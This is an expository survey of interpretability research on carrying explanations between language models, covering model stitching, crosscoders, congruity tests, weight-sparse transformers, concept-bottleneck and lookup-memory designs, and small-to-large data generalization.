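A more detailed experiment on the smaller Gemma-2-2B shows why it may be hard to compare "the addition circuit" across sizes. Sun gave it sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, making 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings formed roughly five groups, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums in which the first number was longer. Accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first. Some components mattered for all the sums, but the model did not process all addition in the same way.

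If a larger model used one circuit for all 64 combinations, whether it matched the smaller model would depend on which sums the researchers chose. Circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) raise the same difficulty because they are affected by wording. A fair comparison has to cover several versions of the task in both models.

### What a match between sizes can show

Researchers usually compare sizes on tasks that small models can already do, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare. This makes agreement more likely, since a new method would improve a larger model's performance little if the old one already works. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, all the models except the smallest ended training with similar performance on the four tasks. Finding the same method on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks where larger models perform much better, and Tigges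 and colleagues expect that trends might differ on harder tasks.

Some skills appear only in large models, such as Chinchilla's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. If a small model lacks a skill, researchers have no explanation of it from that model to test in the larger one. At best, they can ask whether the large model's skill is built from parts that the small model already had, such as attention heads that copy a word into the answer.

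The most informative tasks are probably those that a small model can only partly do. For example, Gemma-2-2B gets many long sums wrong. If a larger model in the same family gets them right, researchers could test whether it uses the small model's circuits more reliably or uses a more general procedure instead. They would learn more about the effect of size from either result than from another pair of models that both complete the sentence about John and Mary.

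Such a study would also need several training runs at each size, because a difference between two sizes may be due to chance. A mechanism can appear in different places in two models of the same size, even if it develops at about the same time in both, as Trott found for attention to the previous token. The Pythia models he used, trained with nine seeds at each size, go up to 410 million weights, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's size. Training several copies of a much larger model to measure this variation would be very expensive.

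## Methods for carrying an interpretation to another network

Researchers who have interpreted one network would like to reuse that work on the next. If both networks represent similar information, a researcher may be able to fit a translation between their activations and use it to move a probe, a steering direction or a whole dictionary of features from one to the other. Other methods compare the two networks' features or algorithms to find out how much of the earlier interpretation still applies.

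### Joining the halves of two networks

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. Both networks' weights stay fixed while a small map between them is trained to convert the first network's activations into a form the second can use. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured success by the stitching penalty, which is the error of the joined network minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers. If that network gets 5% of images wrong by itself and 7% with the other network's early layers, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

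The map between the two networks has to be simple, usually linear, because a more powerful one could learn the task on its own. As a check, Bansal and colleagues joined an untrained network with random weights to a trained one. The combined network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when many of its layers came from the random network, so the map alone could not have produced their other results.

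When the early layers of one image classifier were stitched to the later layers of another trained from a different seed, performance fell by at most about 3 points. Early layers from a network trained for longer or on more data even improved a weaker network. CKA, one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues used, sometimes gave networks with different seeds a score near zero. It counts every difference between the activations, whereas a stitch can discard whatever the later layers don't need. For example, adding 1,000 random numbers to a network's activations lowers the CKA score, but a stitch can discard them.

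For the same reason, a successful stitch doesn't show that two networks use the same algorithm. Suppose someone splits the four-neuron network described earlier, which checks whether two inputs differ, into two networks. One keeps neurons 1 and 2, and the other keeps the counting circuit, neurons 3 and 4. A linear map can add up neurons 1 and 2, pass on the total in place of neuron 3, and pass on 0 in place of neuron 4:

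| a, b | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | What the map passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The joined network answers all four inputs correctly, so the penalty is zero. But for the input 1, 1, its last step receives 0 and 0 instead of the usual 2 and 1. Both networks contain the information about whether the numbers differ, but they compute it differently.

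Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy after a stitch even when the borrowed layer came from much deeper in its own network than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the map produces activations that lead to similar results, rather than recreating the ones the later layers normally receive.

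One precaution is to train the map to reproduce the second network's activations instead of its answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this approach, called direct matching, with the more common task loss matching. In the table, direct matching would reveal the difference, because neurons 1 and 2 give 0, 0 for both the first and the last input, and no map can turn that into 0, 0 for one input and 2, 1 for the other. Even a perfect direct match at one layer would show only that both networks have the same information there. They could have computed it differently in earlier layers and could use it differently in later ones.

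### Moving probes and features to a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching between language models of the same family. They trained one map up from the small model to the large one and another back down, and rewarded the two maps for undoing each other. They then joined the models and measured the loss at predicting text:

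| Models | Small model | Large model | Small early layers, large late layers | Large early layers, small late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the original ones. That seems generous for Gemma, where the loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the probability of the correct token falls by about 60% on average. Both joined Gemma models also predict worse than either original. The best result is for GPT-2, where joining the small model's early layers to the larger model's late layers gives a model that predicts about as well as GPT-2 small.

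A researcher can use a small model's probe on a large model by mapping the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and applying the probe unchanged. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself.

A transferred SAE was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because the map can't create directions that the small model lacks. If the small model has 512 activations at each position and the larger one has 768, the transferred SAE can detect and write features in only 512 of the 768 dimensions. The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. An SAE for Pythia-160M that started from it needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance, even including the computation for the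 map.

Chen and colleagues took steering directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer in a particular European language and mapped them into the 9B model. For many languages, the mapped direction worked either nearly as well as the larger model's own direction or hardly at all. It tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

The researchers also sorted GPT-2 small's SAE features into structural ones, such as one active on the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as one active on food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Larger models may therefore use much of their extra width for more specific meanings, while processing grammar in a similar way. That would fit the expectation that procedures recur more reliably than stored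 details, but the sorting was noisy and the measure of transfer was only a correlation. One feature made an attention head less active in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, but in GPT-2 medium it also made another head more active, so a feature can gain a function in a larger model.

*VERS* (2026) mapped a single steering direction from the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, into larger versions of up to 235 billion weights. At every size, steering shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs in which they expressed doubt, but the researchers had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

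A more complicated tool was less successful. It uses a pair of trained models, in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. On the 1.7B model, the rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance. On two larger models, connected to it by linear maps, they explained only 33% to 39%. The descriptions contained little information specific to the larger model and mostly reflected what the small model would have represented for the same text.

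### Reading and steering across families

Each of these maps connects models from the same family, which usually share training data and a tokenizer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using neutral text with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment, the concepts they later tested.

They first showed that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for steering. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ on average by one unit along each of two directions. Among reviews of the same kind, the variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second. If variation along the two directions is independent, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, so it gives the second direction nine times as much weight as the first. The mean difference,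 which researchers often use for steering, weights them equally.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. To compare them, they set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that were best for steering the model were at least as close to the mean difference as those that were best for reading the concept.

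Steering directions and probes also need different maps. A steering direction is a change to the old model's activations, so the forward map converts it into a change to the new model's. A probe takes the old model's activations as input, so the backward map converts the new model's activations into the old model's before the probe is applied. If M is the matrix of the backward map and w is the old probe, this is the same as applying a new probe, Mᵀw, directly to the new model's activations.

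The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own probes. For example, if the new model's own probe has an AUC of 0.80 and the transferred one has 0.76, the transferred probe keeps 0.26 / 0.30, or about 87%, because chance is 0.50. Steering directions kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The gap between probes and steering is therefore a consistent tendency that still needs a stronger test.

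A probe can also work on a model from another family without a fitted map. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a set of reference inputs. A question's activations can be more similar to one reference's than to another's in both models, even if the two models' activations have nothing else in common. On mathematics problems, these probes predicted whether another model's unfinished solution would be correct, with an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes trained on each model separately.

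By contrast, ordinary probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, although the two models have the same width and depth. The new method also failed in one case. On questions about truthfulness, probes from every other model were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, even though a probe trained on that model worked well. The model contained the information, but in a form that the reference inputs did not reveal.

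If labelled examples are available, training a new probe is often better than transferring the old one. On the eight successor models in Tsatsos, new probes for harmful requests had AUCs 0.006 to 0.034 higher than those of the old probes applied unchanged. Transfer is more useful when labels are expensive or when a monitor has to work on the day a new model arrives.

### One dictionary for two models

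Stitching translates something a researcher has already found, so it can't reveal anything new in the second model. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary of features for two models, usually to find differences between them. For each piece of text, it takes in both models' activations and computes a single list of feature strengths, which it uses to rebuild each model's activations separately. Each feature therefore has one strength, f, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each.

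Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The original kind of crosscoder, from 2024, minimises

error in base model + error in chat model + λ × Σ f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where ‖d_base‖ and ‖d_chat‖ are the lengths of a feature's two directions, the sum is over all features, and λ sets how strongly the last term discourages the use of many features.

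If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction in the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore used the lengths to sort features, with the score

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two).

A feature scores 0 if it is found only in the base model, 0.5 if its lengths in the two models are equal, and 1 if it is found only in the chat model. A feature with a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model scores 0.75. The original crosscoder seemed to divide Gemma's features into three distinct groups, one of which contained 3,176 features that appeared only in the chat model.

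Most of these features were not specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues traced the mistake to two effects of the training objective. The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weak in one model. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. A base direction of length x adds (0.2 − x)² + 0.4x to the objective. This is 0.08 when x is 0.2 and 0.04 when x is 0, so training shrinks the base direction to zero and the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

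The second effect, latent decoupling, splits a shared feature into two. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds λ × 2 to the objective, and so do two separate features, one in each model, that are active on the same text. The objective therefore does not favour the shared version, so a concept that both models have can appear in the dictionary as one chat feature and one base feature.

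To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of a feature's chat contribution that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.2, although the lengths suggest that the base model lacks the feature entirely. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, they also fitted the crosscoder's errors and reconstructions separately, because shrinkage leaves the missing information in the errors, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction under another feature.

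Another kind of crosscoder, BatchTopK, largely avoids both problems. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise the length of their directions. Training therefore no longer pushes weak directions to zero, and splitting a shared feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of supposedly chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With the new crosscoder, the half of these features with the highest length scores closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original crosscoder, the length score did not identify the important features.

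Some of the new features had clear meanings, such as one that was active when a user stated something false. But over full replies, the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the chat model has newly learned from an old one that is now active in different contexts. In the second case, an old explanation of the concept might still be largely right.

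### Comparing models from different developers

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applies crosscoders to separately trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Comparing these models presents many of the same difficulties as comparing successive generations of one model, such as different architectures and tokenizers.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features first, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a Qwen feature that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broader version of the Qwen feature. Their crosscoder also recovered more of the 102 known model-specific concepts in a test on artificial data than the ordinary one did, but usually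 with more false positives.

The number of model-specific features is a poor measure of how different two models are, because the researchers choose it in advance. They set it at 5% of the dictionary for Llama and Qwen. To check whether these features were exclusive to one model, they mapped each one into the other model, steered with it and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to compare the resulting behaviour. They counted a failure to steer as evidence that the other model lacked the feature. But if steering directions transfer less well than probes, the other model might represent the concept and still not respond to the mapped direction.

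Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to transfer a direction from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, in Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in a similar way.

Even without reserved features, the count depends on the researchers' choices. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and found 18,940 shared features and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. It counted features with length scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, whereas Minder and colleagues used 0.4 to 0.6 and treated a feature as specific only below 0.1 or above 0.9. Training each crosscoder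 twice would also help show whether an unmatched feature is a real difference, since SAE features vary with the seed.

Crosscoders can cover more than two versions of a model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives each feature a separate direction for every stage of training on a series of tasks, so researchers can follow how the feature changes. This tests whether features persist, and it avoids the main weakness of applying one old SAE throughout training, because the dictionary accounts for every stage.

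### Testing whether two models share an algorithm

A shared dictionary still doesn't show that two models combine their features in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a test for this that does not require a description of either algorithm. It works as follows for two models, A and B:

1. Find components of A that have no effect on its answers to the task.
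2. Change or remove some of them to make a variant, A*, which should use the same algorithm as A. Make B* from B in the same way.
3. Run the task through the models and measure how well a linear map converts one model's activations into another's, and vice versa.
4. Give one point if A is at least as similar to A* as to B, and another if B is at least as similar to B* as to A.
5. Repeat this n times and add up the points, s.

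The result, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the total number of points and n is the number of rounds. If A and B use the same algorithm, B should look like another variant of A, so each comparison is like a coin toss and the average is about one point per round. If they use different algorithms, each model should nearly always be closer to its own variant, which gives about two points per round. With ten rounds, 11 points give a congruity of 0.9 and 19 points give 0.1.

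Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. For each algorithm, they made 100 transformers with different weights and between two and six layers, all at least 96% accurate.

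Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm and low for networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. The test therefore seems to detect partial similarity as well.

Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models, where earlier studies had found somewhat different circuits. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M would have been enough to explain Pythia-2.8B on this task.

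That conclusion may be too strong. Tigges and colleagues found duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuits of the larger Pythia models but not in Pythia-160M's, so an explanation of the smaller model would omit part of the larger models' circuits. The Pythia models also share data and design, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. A more informative test would compare two models from the same family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

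Some of the scores have no explanation yet. Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that these models' name mover heads might have something in common. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. When they compared two different tasks performed by the same network, GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction and naming a word's part of speech, congruity was 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms.

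Proven bounds relate the similarity of activations to the difference between two interpretations. The upper bound includes a term for how much the possible implementations of each interpretation vary. A detailed interpretation has few implementations, so similar activations are strong evidence of a match. But an interpretation like "name the person mentioned only once" has a huge number, so the bound gives very little information.

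The biggest practical limitation is the need to know something about the circuit first. Sun and Toneva point out that it is enough to identify unimportant components, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. But components that seem unimportant one at a time can matter together, as in the full four-neuron network, so a variant made by removing several might no longer use the same algorithm. For IOI, years of published work had already identified the relevant heads. No such list would exist for an unfamiliar behaviour in a new model. Even a perfect score would show only that two models match, not what either of them does.

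### Repeating the analysis automatically

If analyzing a network took little enough effort, developers could run the same software on every new model and replace all the explanations, so they would not need the old ones to stay accurate.

For individual features, Barez and colleagues describe a pipeline that needs little human work. It trains an SAE on the new model, and a language model proposes a description of each feature, such as "names of fruit". A second language model, the simulator, then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

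The compute required grows with the size of the dictionary. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. If a simulator read just 1,000 tokens to check each feature, it would process about 131 million tokens for one layer. Starting from a transferred SAE could reduce the compute needed for training. Features that start this way also rotate less during training, so their old descriptions might serve as first guesses for the simulator to test.

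A high correlation shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not what the model uses the feature for or how features work together. Automated methods can already find the components of many circuits, but people still do most of the explaining, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). The paper introduces a benchmark for AI agents that try to do this by working out what a circuit's components do and how they connect.

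*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested a system that designs its own experiments and revises its hypotheses after seeing the results. The researchers compared the system's explanations on six circuit-analysis tasks with those published by human experts. The explanations appeared to agree, but closer examination showed that this agreement was an unreliable sign of success.

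An agent's language model may have been trained on the original paper, so the agent could repeat the published explanation from memory without learning it from the experiments. This would be especially harmful after retraining, because the errors would be concentrated where the new model had changed. For example, an agent that repeated the GPT-2 account of IOI while analysing Pythia would be mostly right, but it would be wrong about which name the copy-suppression heads suppress.

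*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a check based on functional similarity, or whether components behave alike, which doesn't need a human explanation for comparison. If an agent puts two heads in the same group, one can test whether they have similar effects, though this doesn't show that the agent labeled them correctly. The researchers describe the check as a first step that leaves some problems unsolved.

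## Changing the training, or explaining it, instead of the finished network

So far, researchers have had to work with whatever network ordinary training produced. Developers could instead train networks that are easier to interpret or that store facts in a separate memory. Researchers could also explain a model's behaviour by studying its training rather than its weights.

### Training with most weights at zero

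In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. After every training step, the method keeps a limited number of weights in each matrix, those largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. If the limit were two, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep only 0.9 and −0.5. A weight at zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The limit usually tightens gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

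The networks also have a separate dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens often follow which.

The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they used an automated method to search for the smallest set of parts that kept the loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with all other parts fixed at their average activations. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts, so a neuron that reads one activation and writes to one other counts as two.

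Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two neurons flag the opening quotation mark and record its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average, and the full network indeed started closing long nested lists with too few brackets. They could also make it close a simple list with too many brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

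Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, perhaps because those weights can go in more places and each neuron needs fewer of them. A network with more weights can therefore be easier to explain, but almost all the extra weights here are zero. Ordinary larger models also have more nonzero weights, so this result is only weak evidence about them. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so further training might leave an old explanation incomplete.

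The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and the nonzero weights are scattered. The researchers don't expect such models to ever match the most capable ones. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "terrible" but says weight sparsity guarantees there are no interference weights, the useless connections that Turner, Wu and Batson found in an ordinary transformer.

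### Whether the small circuits are real

Fixing parts of a network at their average output can create conditions that never occur in the full network. If a neuron outputs 0 for single quotation marks and 2 for double ones, its average is 1, a value it never takes. A circuit might work only because the rest of the network is fixed at such values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes its own circuits as "by no means maximally faithful", and reports that a stricter test was much harder to pass. Jacob Drori replicated the main results in 2026, but argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations.

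The long-list experiment is evidence on the other side, at least for the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted a surprising mistake by the full network. Gao and colleagues also found that performance dropped severely when they removed only the circuits. By contrast, the four-neuron network described earlier contains two circuits for the same task, so removing one would change nothing.

Many parts also have functions outside the task being studied. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by using a language model to test whether individual weights can be understood across all the training text.

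Setting weights to zero doesn't seem to be enough to make a network's circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied an image classifier that researchers had made sparse only after its original training. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits for recognising each class took up slightly more of the network than before. Removing 70% is a much milder restriction than keeping one weight in 1,000, but the result suggests that how a network becomes sparse matters.

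### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

Sparse models take too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate conversion and also rewards the pair for matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

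The researchers gave a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers, a text with a double quotation mark. They changed the activation that recorded the type of mark in the sparse model, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well.

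Bridges are a stricter test than the single stitches described earlier, because the two models have to correspond at every layer. But like stitches, they don't prove that the models use the same algorithm, so the sparse circuit is only a hypothesis about the dense model.

The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks in this test resembled the nine-connection circuit from a separately trained network, a small, informal example of recurrence. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same basic circuits appear in sparse and dense models of all sizes, and suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger models. One could test this by keeping a sparse model fixed and fitting new bridges to the next version of the dense model. If the new bridges worked as well as the old ones, much of the old explanation would probably still apply.

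### Steerling's fixed list of concepts

The company Guide Labs uses a different constraint. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has to express its predictions partly through a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company labels the training text with these concepts and trains the model to detect them. A module near the output then splits the model's activations into three parts:

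activations = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

The discovered concepts are features the model learns for itself. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* notes that they typically far outnumber the known concepts. The model's last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from known concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder. If "Paris" gets 3 points from known concepts, 2 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder, its score is 5.5, and the concepts with human labels explain 3 of those points.

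The company claims that it could predict how interpretable Steerling-8B would be from much smaller models. It measured how accurately the models detected known concepts, how well they kept known and discovered concepts apart, how much of each prediction went through concepts, and whether the words each concept promoted matched its label. All four measures improved with more computation. For each one, the company fitted a formula of the form

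m = e ± A × C^−β,

where m is the measure, C is the amount of training computation, e is the value that m approaches, and A and β are fitted constants. Steerling-8B was close to the prediction on three measures and better than predicted on keeping the two kinds of concept apart. Model size and the amount of text had different effects. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more text brought concepts closer to their labels. Including both in the formula explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for computation alone.

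The company reported these results itself, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared. The results also concern properties the company trains for. Ordinary language models get predictably better at their training objective as they grow, so it isn't very surprising that a model trained to detect labelled concepts gets better at that as it grows.

A forum poster doubts that the concepts in *Steerling-8B* have any causal effect on the model's decisions. The concepts must have some effect, because their contributions are part of each token's score. But the layers below the module are an ordinary transformer, which could compute an answer in some other way and then activate the concepts that fit it.

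The fixed list gives each concept the same label in every version of the model, so nobody has to match features between versions, as researchers must with SAEs. But the list keeps only the labels the same. The earlier layers of the next version might detect the same concept by a different method, and a new concept would be unlabelled unless the company added it to the list and to the training text.

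### Moving facts into a lookup memory

OpenAI's table of common token pairs stores very simple data outside the main network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, took this idea much further with Engram, a memory designed at DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that ordinary transformers waste layers on looking things up. One model that earlier researchers had studied took six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the first few represented only Wales.

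Engram works as follows at each position in the text:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Put each sequence through several fixed formulas. Each formula gives the number of an entry in a large table.
3. Read the lists of numbers stored in those entries and join them together.
4. Compare the result with the model's current activations to get a gate value between 0 and 1.
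5. Multiply what the memory returned by the gate value and add it to the activations.

The gate value is σ(h · k / √d), where h is the rescaled activations, k is a rescaled list of numbers computed from the memory, d is the number of entries in each, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If "Milky Way" appears in a text about chocolate bars, the gate can block the table's information about the galaxy.

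Part of the lookup is easy to understand, because anyone can calculate which Engram entries a phrase uses without running the network. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team could not work out how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to a sport. It is harder to tell what the Engram entries mean. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs, so in a table with 16 million entries, over 600 pairs share each entry on average. Using several formulas makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their entries, but no single entry records one fact.

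Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same text. One had 5.7 billion of its weights in an Engram memory:

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

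DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion weights in two Engram memories. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also describes a version in a Qwen model.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model. Scores fell to 29–44% of their original level on factual tests and to 81–93% on reading comprehension tests. The model therefore relies on the memory much more for facts than for questions about a supplied text. The curvature edit to OLMo-2 produced a similar contrast, but by removing weights from a finished model.

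These figures do not mean that the table held more than half of the model's facts. The model had never run without its memory, and the researchers warn that switching the memory off may cause other problems. The memory also uses only the last few tokens. When someone asks who Prince Charles's first wife was, the table might supply her name, or it might only help to identify Prince Charles so that later layers can recall her name. In either case, the model would fail to answer correctly with the memory switched off.

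Nobody seems to have tested whether the rest of the network is easier to interpret. It may not be, because training can use the freed layers for something else. Layer 5 of the model with Engram was most similar, by the CKA measure described earlier, to about layer 12 of the model without it. The improvement in reasoning also suggests that the remaining weights do more work. Because similar layers sit at different depths in the two designs, an explanation based on a mechanism's depth probably wouldn't carry over from one to the other. The two 26.7-billion-weight models would be a good pair for a direct test, in which researchers looked for the same circuits in both and compared the circuits' sizes.

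A separate memory might also help explanations persist. If a developer updated only the table, the weights that carry out procedures would stay the same, but they might behave differently because the table's contents affect every later layer. In a model trained from scratch with the same formulas, a phrase would use the same entries, but the numbers in them would probably represent something different.

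### How training data affects small and large models

Explaining a model through its training data avoids comparing weights. If adding medical text makes both a small and a large model better at medical questions, that explanation holds for both, however they compute the answers. Developers rely on this when they test a dataset on a small model before training a large one.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how far such results carry over. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers, and measured each model's loss on six tests. They then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one. The table shows how much of the variation in the 760-million-weight models' losses the 57-million-weight models explained,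 although their training used 175 times less computation:

| Test | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 99% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 99% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 97% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 97% |
| Mixed text (the Pile) | 89% |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 65% |

The small models could be useful guides even when they did no better than guessing, as on HellaSwag. A better dataset can raise the probability of the right answer without making it the model's first choice.

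The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computation than the largest, were poor predictors of how the choice of dataset would affect large models on SQuAD and TriviaQA. On some tests, results on individual questions were also harder to predict than averages. Small and large models responded similarly to the choice of dataset on most HellaSwag questions, but often responded differently on SQuAD.

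Khaddaj and colleagues also tried to trace image classifiers' outputs to particular training images. They gave each training image a fixed weight for its effect on a test image, then used these weights to predict the loss after training on random subsets of the images. For ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was about 0.21 when the weights came from the largest network, and at least 0.19 when they came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The small networks were therefore nearly as useful as the large one, though the predictions were poor in both cases. The researchers attribute the low correlations to current methods and the randomness of training.

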